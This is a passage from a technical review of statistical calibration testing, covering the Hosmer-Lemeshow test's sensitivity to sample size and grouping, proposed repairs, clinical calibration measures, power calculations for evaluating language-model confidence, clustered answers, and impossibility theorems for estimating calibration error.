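Kramer and Zimmerman (2007), in *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care*, showed by simulation that the Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejects a slightly miscalibrated model more often as the sample grows. They generated patients whose risk of dying depended on 23 variables, and made observed mortality differ from predicted mortality by 0.4%. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. At the 5% level, the test rejected the model in 10% of runs with 5,000 patients, 34% with 10,000 and 100% with 50,000. When the predictions were exactly right, the rejection rate did not depend on the number of patients.

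These sample sizes were realistic, since older intensive-care models used data from 5,000 to 10,000 patients and newer ones from about 50,000. A model could therefore pass the test and later fail it only because a hospital registry had collected more records. Kramer and Zimmerman advised readers to look at the number of patients and at the observed and predicted risks in each group before drawing conclusions from a significant result.

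### Low power in small samples

In a small sample, a model may pass because the test has little chance of detecting its errors. Hosmer, Hosmer and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Logistic Regression Model*, measured that chance for nine tests, with Lemeshow as one of the authors. They simulated outcomes from a known model, fitted a logistic regression that was wrong in a particular way, and counted how often each test rejected it at the 5% level over 500 repetitions. For the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with ten equal-sized groups, the results included:

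| What the fitted model got wrong | Rejected, n = 100 | Rejected, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a slight curve in the effect of a variable | 29% | 80% |
| Left out a stronger curve | 53% | 97% |
| Used the wrong formula to convert totals into probabilities (probit) | 2% | 22% |
| Same, with an asymmetric formula | 17% | 30% |
| Left out a variable and its strong interaction with another | 5% | 7% |

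A test that ignored the data and rejected at random 5% of the time would have about as much power as the last row shows. None of the nine tests had much more power to detect the missing interaction. In extra simulations with 100 cases and a wider spread of the continuous variable, power rose to around 40%.

The power was low because calibration only requires predictions to match outcomes on average among patients given the same prediction. In the last row, patients at the top of the continuous variable's range had a 20% risk if they lacked a second characteristic and a 90% risk if they had it. The fitted model did not include this characteristic, so it could only predict about 55% for all of them. About 55% did have the event, so the prediction was close to calibrated even though it was far from each patient's actual risk. No test that compares predictions with outcomes only at each level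 of predicted risk can reliably detect such an error. Similarly, a language model that is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions could report 70% confidence on all of them and pass if the test set contained equal numbers of each.

Yang and Yang (2025), in *A Study on Reproducibility and the Reliability of the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, looked for published models that had passed the test despite fitting poorly. They obtained usable data for nine models from seven papers. For models from four of the papers, they found additional variables or finer categories that improved the fit, and concluded that inadequate models had passed the test. That conclusion is too strong, because one of the four failed the test when they reran it. Finding a better model also doesn't show that the others were miscalibrated, since a model can ignore useful information and still be calibrated.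 In a separate experiment, they generated outcomes at random, with a 90% chance of the event for everyone, and models with useless predictors almost always passed. But a model that predicts about 90% for everyone is calibrated in that situation, so these passes don't show that the test misses miscalibration. The experiment does show that the test is unsuitable for choosing predictors, which is how one of the published studies had used it.

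Complex models may weaken the test further. In *Improving the Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test in Large Models with Replicated Trials*, Surjanovic and Loughin (2021) found that the test loses power as the model grows, if the sample size is fixed and some cases share identical characteristics.

Researchers still treat a high p-value as evidence of calibration, an inference Greenland and colleagues warn against. The rheumatoid arthritis study, for example, describes its predictions as "statistically indistinguishable" from the outcomes because the p-value was 0.921.

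### The effect of groups, ties and software

Hosmer and colleagues fitted one model of low birth weight to data on 189 births, using six statistics packages. All six produced the same coefficients, and hence the same predicted risks, but not the same test result:

| Package | H | p |
|---|---|---|
| BMDP | 18.11 | 0.020 |
| SYSTAT | 14.70 | 0.065 |
| LogXact | 13.08 | 0.109 |
| Stata | 12.59 | 0.127 |
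| Statistix | 12.11 | 0.147 |
| SAS | 11.83 | 0.159 |

The packages placed the boundaries between the ten groups slightly differently. Only a user of BMDP would have rejected the model at the 5% level. Hosmer and colleagues concluded that the results of such tests may depend more on the boundaries than on the model's fit.

They had added small random amounts to the mothers' ages and weights to prevent ties (patients with identical predicted risks). If a group boundary falls among tied patients, their order in the data file can determine which group each one goes into. In *One model, several results*, Bertolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2000) ran the test on 1,393 intensive-care patients in every possible order and obtained about a million different p-values, from 0.01 to 0.95.

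SAS avoids this by keeping patients with identical characteristics in the same group, which makes group sizes uneven. The issue matters for language models because their stated confidence takes so few distinct values. Dai and Wang found that the three most common values made up 85% of GPT-5.2's responses, so an analyst could not form ten equal groups without splitting ties.

The number of groups matters too. Henzi and colleagues tested predictions of credit card default for 6,000 customers in Taiwan, using five reasonable grouping methods, each with 5 to 20 groups. After they recalibrated the predictions, the 80 p-values ranged from almost 0 to 0.91, and about half fell below 0.05, so a researcher could have reached either verdict by choosing the grouping. The original, clearly miscalibrated predictions failed under all 80 groupings.

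Some data sets are less sensitive to the number of groups. Yang and Yang varied it from 5 to 16 for their nine models. The p-values often changed substantially, in several cases by as much as 0.6, but the test's conclusion never changed for any model. They also cite an example from the statistician Paul Allison in which p rose from 0.0499 with eight groups to 0.11 with nine and 0.64 with eleven. The number of groups matters most when the evidence is borderline, which is also when an analyst has the most reason to try a different number.

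### What a p-value leaves out

Even a stable p-value would not show the size or direction of the error. In the table of 4,317 patients, the model predicted a 34.0% death rate in the eighth group, but 39.7% died. In the tenth group it predicted 63.1%, but 59.7% died. The model may therefore underestimate moderately high risks and overestimate the highest ones. The overall p-value of 0.32 does not reveal this pattern, because the test squares the gaps and so removes their signs.

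The gap in the eighth group could still be due to chance. It is about 2.5 standard deviations, and in roughly one of every nine calibrated models, the worst of ten groups would be at least that far off. A clinician would want to see the gap with an uncertainty interval, especially if a treatment decision depended on risks between 30% and 40%.

A p-value also depends on both the size of the error and the amount of data. The p-value of 0.02 in the second table came from an ECE of 1.2 points and 8,634 patients. With 200 patients, the same p-value would require gaps more than six times as large, which would give an ECE of nearly eight points.

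### What the test gets right

The test does work for its intended purpose, which is checking whether the predictions could be exactly right. When Hosmer and colleagues fitted the correct model, the ten-group test rejected it in 3.2% to 6.4% of runs across nine settings and two sample sizes, close to the intended 5%. Henzi and colleagues found rates between 4.5% and 6.2% on new data. Kramer and Zimmerman's 100% rejection rate at 50,000 patients was also correct, because the simulated model was wrong.

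A rejection in a modest sample is useful evidence of a problem, provided that the analyst fixed the groups beforehand and used the right degrees of freedom. A rejection in a huge sample is much weaker evidence because, as Lane points out, real data never match the ideal perfectly. Doctors and patients need to know whether the predictions are close enough to act on.

### Attempts to repair the test

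Several repairs aim to stop large samples from rejecting every model. Paul, Pennell and Lemeshow proposed in 2013 that analysts use more groups as the sample grows. A fixed amount of miscalibration raises H in proportion to n, while the chance variation in H grows with the square root of the number of groups. Keeping the two in balance requires the number of groups to grow with n². Their rule for samples between 1,000 and 25,000, when both outcomes are common enough, is

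G = 2 + 8(n/1000)².

This rule gives 10 groups for 1,000 patients, 34 for 2,000 and 130 for 4,000. For 25,000 patients it gives 5,002 groups, or about five patients per group, the recommended minimum. Lemeshow explains that above 25,000 patients the rule no longer works and the test again becomes too powerful.

Yu, Xu and Zhu (2017), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large data sets*, object that the rule also performs poorly for some models in simulations. They instead propose estimating how far miscalibration has shifted H and standardizing that shift. A more basic drawback of adding groups is that it makes the test about as weak with 20,000 patients as with 1,000, which wastes most of the information in the larger sample.

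Lemeshow describes two further approaches for large data sets. The first is to repeat the test with many different numbers of groups. A model of intensive-care mortality passed all 28 versions of the test on the 37,913 patients used to fit it. On 4,212 new patients, it passed 14 of 15 versions but failed with 50 groups (p = 0.02), so an analyst who had used only that version would have rejected it. The second approach, for samples of at least 100,000, is to draw 100 subsets of 5,000 patients and reject the model if it fails the test on more than ten of them. In simulations, the test had too little power with smaller subsets, and it rejected too many correct models when the total sample was smaller.

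Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, change the question. They define a measure of misfit, ε, that does not depend on sample size, and test whether it exceeds a tolerated value ε₀. Liu and Fernández (2020), in *Discussion on "Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models"*, give the estimate as

ε = √(max(H − d, 0) / n),

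where d is the number of degrees of freedom. Subtracting d removes the noise, much like the debiased calibration error of Kumar and colleagues. What remains is roughly the typical gap between prediction and frequency, measured in standard deviations of a single outcome.

The suggested tolerance is the misfit that would be borderline significant in a sample of one million, which is about 0.0027 with ten groups and eight degrees of freedom. For predictions near 80%, that is a gap of about a tenth of a percentage point. A user who considers a two-point gap harmless would have to choose a tolerance about 18 times larger. The suggested value follows a statistical convention and does not reflect any judgement about how much error would hurt patients.

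Liu and Fernández extended the method to outcomes with three to five ordered categories and simulated small errors with up to a million cases. The modified test never rejected, while the ordinary version rejected in 52% to 72% of runs at the largest sample size. The lack of rejections may be an artefact of the paper's p-value formula, which contains nε₀ although the paper's definition of ε implies nε₀². With a million cases and three categories, nε₀ is above 3,000 while nε₀² is about 11, and using the larger value would make rejection almost impossible.

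A pass is ambiguous even when the test is calculated correctly, because the null hypothesis is that the misfit is tolerable. A model tested on a small sample will usually pass because there is too little evidence to reject that hypothesis. Equivalence tests avoid this problem by reversing the hypotheses. The confidence interval that Nattino and colleagues construct for ε is more useful than a pass, since its upper end shows how large the misfit could be.

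Henzi and colleagues address the grouping problem with a test that needs no groups. It uses an e-value, which is like the money held by a sceptic who started with one unit and bet against the model. The sceptic uses a random half of the data to estimate how often events happen at each predicted risk, assuming that this frequency never falls as predicted risk rises, and then bets on the other half. Suppose the model predicts 80% and the sceptic's estimate is 70%. The sceptic's money is multiplied by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 if the event happens and by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 if it does not. If the true chance is 80%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the sceptic cannot expect to gain. If it is 70%, the average is about 1.06, and the gains compound over many cases.

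An e-value above 20 counts as rejection at the 5% level. Averaged over 10,000 random splits of the Taiwanese data, the e-value was about 7 × 10²⁸ for the original predictions and 20.04 for the recalibrated ones, on which the 80 classical tests had disagreed. A more stable recalibration lowered it to 6.14. In simulations, the e-value test had lower power than the classical test. Henzi and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because analysts often run the classical test on vast data sets, where it rejects nearly everything. With a few hundred cases, however, lower power makes a pass even weaker evidence of calibration. The e-value also measures the strength of evidence, so it does not replace an estimate of the error.

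### What clinical researchers report instead

Much clinical work now describes miscalibration instead of just testing for it. The simplest description uses two numbers from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, for instance, events predicted at 90% happen 75% of the time, and those predicted at 10% happen 25% of the time. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too moderate.

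When the slope is 1, a positive intercept means that events are more frequent than predicted, so the model underestimates risk. The sign is easy to misread. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a study of a hospital screening tool, describes a positive intercept as overestimation, the opposite of what the equation implies.

Two numbers cannot describe every shape of error, so researchers also draw a smoothed calibration curve. The curve estimates how often the event occurs at each predicted risk, using patients with similar predictions instead of fixed groups. The "calibration belt", which Lemeshow presents as an alternative to his own test, adds a confidence band to such a curve. Where the band lies entirely above or below the diagonal, there is evidence that the model under- or overestimates risk in that range. The belt's test gave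 p = 0.299 for the 200 intensive-care patients, compared with 0.857 from the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. The model passes both tests, but the belt also shows where there are too few data to rule out substantial errors.

The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) reduces the smoothed curve to one number. If c(p) is the curve's estimate of the event frequency at predicted risk p, then

ICI = (1/n) Σ |c(p_i) − p_i|,

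with the sum running over all n patients. This is ECE with a smooth curve in place of the bins. The malnutrition study reports the same quantity as Eavg, along with Emax, the largest distance between the curve and the diagonal. The ICI has a natural unit and doesn't grow with the sample size, which makes it easier to interpret than H. However, noise still inflates it for a well-calibrated model, as it does ECE, and the result depends on how strongly the analyst smooths the curve.

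These measures correspond to the four levels of calibration that Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, distinguish:

| Level | Requirement | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | Compare the two averages |
| Weak | Predictions are neither too high or low nor too extreme or moderate on average | Intercept 0, slope 1 |
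| Moderate | Among patients with predicted risk p, a share p have the event | Smoothed curve, ICI |
| Strong | The prediction is right for every combination of patient characteristics | Not achievable in practice |

Each level implies the ones above it in the table, as *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes, but not the ones below it. A model that is right 70% of the time at both 50% and 90% confidence can have perfect mean calibration, yet its slope is 0. A model whose calibration curve winds around the diagonal can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 without being moderately calibrated. The logistic regression with the missing interaction was close to moderate calibration but far from strong calibration.

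Checking important subgroups separately can reveal some failures of strong calibration. The malnutrition study did this by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance, and resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty of each measure. But each split leaves fewer patients per estimate, and small samples are a problem for the descriptive measures as well as the test. *Development and validation of a predictive model for severe radiation-induced esophagitis*, a study from October 2025, reports a Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value of 0.449 as a sign of acceptable fit, alongside a slope of 1.16 and an intercept of 0.13. When the researchers corrected the slope and intercept for overfitting, their intervals widened substantially because so few patients had developed the complication.

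## How many questions a calibration test needs

Passing a calibration test is informative only if a miscalibrated model would probably have failed it. The probability that such a model fails is the test's power, which depends on the number of questions, the number of groups, the size of the miscalibration, and which confidence levels are wrong and in which direction. The Hosmer-Lemeshow simulations measured power for medical models, but a short calculation gives approximate figures for a language model.

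### A model that is overconfident everywhere

Suppose that a model's accuracy is near 80% and that its confidence is too high by the same amount, δ, on every answer. A tester sorts n answers into ten equal groups and rejects calibration at the 5% level if the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, H, exceeds 18.3. The overconfidence raises the average value of H by

λ = nδ² / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the accuracy, so the denominator is about 0.16. H exceeds 18.3 in 80% of samples once λ reaches 16.2, which gives n = 16.2 × 0.16/δ². For an error of five points, that is about 1,040 questions.

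A simpler test compares the total number of correct answers with the total that the confidences predict. This amounts to computing H with a single group, so it has one degree of freedom and needs a λ of only 7.85. It needs about half as many questions:

| Overconfidence | Ten-group test | Test of average overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 260 | 130 |
| 5 points | 1,040 | 500 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 3,100 |
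| 1 point | 26,000 | 12,600 |

Detecting an error half as large takes four times as many questions. The test needs fewer questions when nearly all answers are right, because outcomes then vary less. With accuracy near 95%, the ten-group test needs about 1,900 questions to detect a two-point error, instead of 6,500. But a two-point error is also more serious at that accuracy, because a model that reports 97% confidence and is right 95% of the time understates how often it is wrong by 40%.

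With 200 questions and accuracy near 80%, the two tests have this much power:

| Overconfidence | Ten-group test | Test of average overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 66% | 94% |
| 5 points | 17% | 42% |
| 2 points | 7% | 11% |

A model that is five points overconfident would therefore pass the ten-group test about five times out of six. Both tests reject a model with a two-point error only slightly more often than a perfectly calibrated model, which they reject 5% of the time.

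### Groups, shape and focused tests

Extra groups do not help to detect uniform overconfidence. The value of λ stays the same however the tester divides the answers, but each group adds its own chance variation to H. The number of questions needed to detect a five-point error with 80% power rises accordingly:

| Groups | Questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 5 | 820 |
| 10 | 1,040 |
| 20 | 1,340 |
| 50 | 1,930 |

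The single-group test does best here because it adds up the gaps with their signs, so consistent overconfidence accumulates while chance deviations in opposite directions partly cancel.

That advantage disappears when the error is concentrated in one group. Suppose a model is 20 points overconfident on a tenth of its answers and calibrated on the rest. Its average overconfidence is two points, so the single-group test still needs about 3,100 questions. The ten-group test needs only about 650 if the overconfident answers fall into one group, because squaring the gaps gives large ones extra weight.

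The single-group test does worse when errors cancel. The model described earlier that is eight points underconfident at 82% confidence and eight points overconfident at 88% has an average confidence equal to its accuracy. The single-group test rejects it about 5% of the time at any sample size, so more questions do not help. A two-group test, with one group for each confidence level, needs only about 200 questions for 80% power. A test of the calibration intercept and slope would also detect that accuracy falls as confidence rises.

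No test detects every shape of error well. In *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, Janssen (2000) proved that any test of whether data come from a specified distribution has high power against only a limited number of unrelated kinds of departure, and nearly flat power against all others. This holds at every sample size, if the departures shrink in step with what that many observations could reveal. He concludes that analysts should find out which departures a test detects best and choose a test that matches their priorities.

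Overconfidence is an obvious priority for a language model, so a test of average overconfidence is a sensible first choice. The tester has to choose it before looking at the reliability diagram, because choosing the test that best fits a visible gap makes false alarms more common. A tester who also wants to detect other patterns of miscalibration can run both tests at the 2.5% level, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%. The test of average overconfidence then needs about 610 questions, instead of 500, to detect a five-point error.

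### The largest useful number of bins

Some errors show up only with narrow bins, so a tester may want as many bins as the data can support. Kipnis derives that number for models that predict a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. For each of n cases, the tester records where the outcome fell, as a percentile of the model's forecast. The tester then divides the percentile range into N equal bins and checks whether the outcomes are spread evenly over them.

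Let ε be the total absolute difference between the bins' actual probabilities and the even spread. For small errors, the best possible test has a signal-to-noise ratio of

u = nε² / √(2N).

For the miscalibration of size ε that is hardest to detect, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to 2Φ(−u/2), where u is the ratio and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This sum is about 0.32 when u is 2 and 0.05 when u is 4. Quadrupling the number of bins halves u, so the tester needs twice as many cases to restore u.

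If R is the largest acceptable sum, solving for N gives the largest number of bins:

N_max = n²ε⁴ / (8[Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2)]²), rounded down.

Kipnis's example has fifty swings and a true error of 0.127. With n = 5,000 and R = 0.1, the formula allows at most 303 bins, which is enough to resolve the swings. In his simulations, the risk of error is high with few bins and with very many.

N_max grows with the square of the sample size. With 1,000 cases instead of 5,000, it falls to 12 bins, which is far too few to resolve fifty swings, so no number of equal bins both reveals the error and meets the target.

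These numbers do not apply directly to right-or-wrong answers, because ε measures how unevenly the outcomes are spread over percentiles. An ε of 0.127 is therefore not a 12.7-point gap between confidence and accuracy. The trade-off still applies, because with a large number of groups G, the signal-to-noise ratio of H is about nδ²/(p(1 − p)√(2G)). This has the same form as Kipnis's ratio except for the factor p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single answer.

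That approximation is too optimistic when there are few groups. Suppose a model with accuracy near 80% has a uniform error of two points and is tested on 5,000 questions. For a test that detects this error with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the formula allows 12 groups, but the exact chi-squared calculation allows only four, so a tester who plans to use ten groups should use the chi-squared calculation.

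### The smallest error that any test can detect

The calculations so far assume a known shape of error. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies how small an error a test can reliably detect when the shape is unknown. The answer depends on how smoothly the gap between accuracy and confidence varies with confidence, which the paper describes with a parameter s. When s is 1, the gap can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in confidence. When s is 2, the slope of the gap must also change gradually. Smaller values of s allow the gap to vary more jaggedly.

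For right-or-wrong answers, the smallest detectable error is proportional to

n^(−2s/(4s + 1)).

This is a minimax result, meaning that it concerns the best possible test facing the hardest error of a given size and smoothness. Lee and colleagues prove that their test achieves this rate and that no test can improve on it. Their test needs about n^(2/(4s + 1)) bins:

| Smoothness s | Detectable error shrinks as | Increase in n needed to halve it | Bins for n = 10,000 |
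|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 464 |
| 1 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times | 39 |
| 2 | n^(−4/9) | 4.8 times | 7 |

As s increases, the factor by which the number of questions must grow to halve the detectable error approaches four, the same as for uniform overconfidence. If a model spreads probability over K options and the tester checks all the probabilities together, the 1 in the exponent becomes K − 1, so each extra option makes detection harder.

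These rates describe only how the required number of questions grows. The number itself also depends on a constant factor, which can be large and varies with the smoothness, the target error rates and the distribution of confidences.

A calibration test has to assume that the curve is somewhat smooth. If the curve only has to be continuous, it can swing too rapidly for any finite sample to reveal. Lee and colleagues prove that, if continuity is the only assumption, no test with a 5% false alarm rate can guarantee more than a 5% chance of detecting a calibration error of at least 0.1, however many questions the tester uses.

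T-Cal sums squared gaps over bins and subtracts an estimate of the noise, much like the debiased error of Kumar and colleagues. The subtraction can be crucial. In one constructed example, the uncorrected sum is smaller on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one, once the sample is large enough. This happens because the true frequencies are more extreme than the model's probabilities, so the outcomes vary less than they would if the model were calibrated.

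Since nobody knows s in practice, an adaptive version repeats the test with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to a very large number of bins. It divides the 5% false alarm rate among these tests and rejects calibration if any of them does. With 10,000 answers, it runs 24 tests at about 0.2% each. This only slightly increases the smallest error the test can detect, by a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of n.

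Lee and colleagues compared their basic test, T-Cal, with two common alternatives on simulated models whose calibration curves oscillate. One used a fixed number of bins and the other tested the intercept and slope. Even with 10,000 answers, both alternatives missed errors that T-Cal detected, because the oscillations cancelled inside the fixed bins and had little effect on the intercept or slope.

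They also applied the adaptive test to image classifiers. After both were recalibrated with isotonic regression, a ResNet-50 with an ECE of 0.62 points failed on 8,000 images, while a VGG-19 with an ECE of 1.13 points passed. The ResNet-50 failed despite its lower ECE because the test compares each model's result with what chance would produce given that model's confidences, and checks for patterns at several bin widths.

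The theory assumes that confidences are spread fairly evenly over the scale, but most stated confidences are one of a few round numbers. This makes testing easier in one respect, because the tester can check each common value separately and the smoothness of the curve between values no longer matters. Lee and colleagues likewise use a binomial test, without T-Cal's bins, for models with only a few possible outputs.

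They suggest that, if the test does not reject calibration, a user may treat the model as calibrated until contrary evidence appears. This is reasonable advice if the test had high power to detect errors that would matter to the user, but poor advice after a 200-question test, which would usually miss a five-point error. Showing that the error is small requires a different test with its own sample-size calculation.

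### Sample sizes in practice

Clinical researchers have long used rules of thumb for sample size. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a recommendation of at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each. A model that is right 80% of the time would give 100 wrong answers in about 500 questions. With that many questions, the ten-group test would detect a uniform five-point error 42% of the time. With about 1,250 questions, enough for 250 wrong answers, it would detect a five-point error 88% of the time but a two-point error only 17% of the time. The paper found that sample sizes based on simulation were more reliable than such rules.

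Language-model researchers rarely plan sample sizes. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) observes that a benchmark's size usually depends on the available dataset, not on a target power. Some calibration studies are very small. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) tested how the length of a model's reasoning affects its confidence, using 47 trick questions and three random seeds. This left about 40 to 50 valid responses for each reasoning length. In one condition the ECE was 0.050, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.049. The paper calls its estimates "indicative rather than precise". With 45 independent answers and accuracy near 80%, even the test of average overconfidence reaches 80% power only for errors of at least about 17 points.

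A thousand questions may be too few to compare models. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* used 1,000 questions from MMLU to compare a base model with a version trained to agree with users. The ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, but each estimate had a 95% interval about 0.05 wide, so the data could not distinguish a small harmful effect from no effect. The study's significance test also pooled the two models' results and divided them at random, which ignored that both models had answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question. This usually reduces the noise, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

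Tests of other kinds of prediction can require even more data. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) simulated models that predict the average of a quantity instead of the chance of a right answer. Its benchmark test reliably detected the largest of three miscalibrations with more than 10,000 cases, but detected the smallest only about 60% of the time with 50,000.

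### Repeated answers and related questions

All the calculations above treat answers as independent. This assumption fails when a tester samples several answers to one question or asks several questions about one passage. If the model misreads the passage, for example, it may get all of those questions wrong.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. For clusters of m answers each, it is

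design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would provide the same precision. If ρ is 0, every answer counts in full, and if ρ is 1, each cluster counts as one answer.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, and the 2,400 answers gave only about as much information as 407 independent answers.

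Repeated sampling has a limit because the effective number of answers per question approaches 1/ρ as m grows. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark. Ten ratings were therefore worth between one and two independent ratings, and a thousand would have been worth at most two. A tester usually needs new questions to gain power.

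Clustering also causes false alarms if the tester ignores it. Suppose a tester samples five answers to each of 208 questions, 1,040 in all, and the correlation is 0.6. The design effect is 3.4, so the answers are equivalent to about 306 independent ones. A test of average overconfidence that counts all 1,040 as independent would reject a perfectly calibrated model about 29% of the time instead of 5%. Correcting for clustering fixes the false alarm rate, but the ten-group test would then need about 3,540 answers to 707 questions to regain 80% power against a five-point error.

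The effect of clustering varies widely between benchmarks. Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so the questions were worth roughly a ninth as many independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error was only 10% larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule. With correlations near 0.9, the benchmark is worth only about 130 independent questions.

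These figures describe accuracy, and the effective sample size for calibration can differ. For a test of average overconfidence, it depends on how correlated the errors in confidence are, meaning each answer's confidence minus its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). If a model gets most questions about a hard passage wrong but also reports low confidence in its answers, these errors are less correlated than the outcomes. Effective sample size can vary widely with the quantity being estimated. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and 621 for the 95th percentile.

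A tester can account for this by applying Miller's clustered formula to the errors in confidence instead of the accuracy scores. The formula adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster and then squares each total, so errors that tend to occur together increase the standard error. For a binned estimate, the tester can resample whole clusters and recompute the calibration error each time, although this does not remove the estimate's bias. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions within larger AI systems, resamples by group to put intervals around its other metrics but reports calibration error with no measure of uncertainty.

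## Why true calibration error cannot be estimated without assumptions

With enough questions, a tester can precisely measure the binned error for any fixed set of bins. But if a model's confidences vary continuously, no number of questions guarantees a good estimate of the true calibration error unless the tester assumes something about how accuracy changes with confidence.

### The impossibility theorem

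Chatterjee and Barber state the result for the squared form of the true error. Suppose the confidences that a model can report include every value in some interval around c, however narrow. Any estimator then has a bias that depends on the population of questions. In the worst case over all populations, this bias is at least

c(1 − c)/2.

The limit is 0.125 at c = 0.5 and 0.08 at c = 0.8. For comparison, a model whose confidence was off by 35 percentage points on every answer would have a squared error of about 0.125. The formula does not include the sample size, so collecting more data does not lower the limit.

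The proof compares two populations that a tester cannot tell apart. In both, the model's confidences are spread over a narrow band around 50%. In the calibrated population, each answer is right with a probability equal to its confidence, so the squared calibration error is zero. The other population consists of a billion questions, and for each one a random draw, with probability equal to the model's confidence, fixed in advance whether the answer is right. No two questions share a confidence value, so the accuracy at each value is either 0% or 100%. Confidence and accuracy therefore differ by about 50 percentage points at every value, and the squared calibration error is about 0.25.

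The tester draws 1,000 questions at random. The tester could detect that the outcomes are fixed only if a question repeated, and the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 2,000. Without a repeat, samples from the two populations follow exactly the same distribution. Any estimator must therefore have almost the same average in both, although the true calibration errors are 0 and 0.25. The best compromise is an average of 0.125, which is wrong by 0.125 in each case. Drawing a larger sample doesn't remove the problem, because the same argument applies to a larger jagged population.

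Estimating the accuracy at a given confidence requires several answers with that confidence. When nearly every confidence value occurs only once, the tester may see a right answer at 70.31% and a wrong one at 70.32%. A smooth accuracy curve that passes through 70% fits these data, and so does one that drops from 100% to 0% between the two values.

More data can still help in a particular case. Chatterjee and Barber prove that their rank-based estimator converges to the true squared calibration error for any fixed model and population. But the number of answers it needs depends on how irregularly the model's true accuracy varies with its confidence, which the tester does not know.

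### What this means for an upper bound

To certify a model, a developer needs an upper bound on its calibration error, and the original version of the theorem concerns such bounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) considers methods whose upper bound on the L1 calibration error is correct at least 95% of the time in every possible population. It proves that if a model's confidences are continuously distributed, the bound must be at least E|Y − f(X)| in at least 95% of samples.

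This quantity is the average distance between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 80%, it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32 points. The bound will therefore almost always be 32 points or more, even with a billion answers. An ECE with a separate bin for each answer also averages 32 points for this model, so no assumption-free method can do better than this crude choice of bins.

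### A tiny change can create a large error

The true calibration error can also jump when a model's confidences barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that can be read as two equally likely questions, one that a model always gets wrong and one that it always gets right. If the model reports 50% confidence on both, it is perfectly calibrated, because half of its answers are right. If it instead reports 49.9% on the question it gets wrong and 50.1% on the other, its accuracy is 0% at the lower confidence and 100% at the higher one, so its calibration error is 49.9 points.

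Binning gives either answer, depending on the number of bins. With 15 equal-width bins, both confidences fall into the middle bin and the binned error is zero. With 14, a boundary at 50% separates them and the binned error is almost 50 points.

The large error reflects a real property of the confidences, which contain much more information than their values indicate. A user who knew the pattern could accept only answers above 50% and never be wrong. But rounding the confidences to whole percentages would destroy that information and make the model perfectly calibrated again.

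### Assuming a well-behaved curve

The impossibility theorem applies when the calibration curve can have any shape. One way around the theorem is to assume that the curve is smooth, as Lee and colleagues do in their analysis of calibration tests. A weaker assumption is that the curve's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls, is below a known limit. A curve that never falls has a total variation of at most 1, because it can only rise from 0 to 1. In the jagged population of a billion questions, the total variation is around 500 million.

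Assuming that the curve never falls makes a large difference. Under this assumption, Chatterjee and Barber's results imply that the average of their estimator is within 3/n of the true squared error.

Certifying an upper bound takes much more data. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) derive bounds that hold at any sample size. If the calibration curve has limited total variation, the gap between the bound and the true error shrinks in theory as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many answers. A smoother curve improves the rate to n^(−1/3), which lowers that to eight times as many. Even then, they needed about ten million answers to certify the error to within one or two points.

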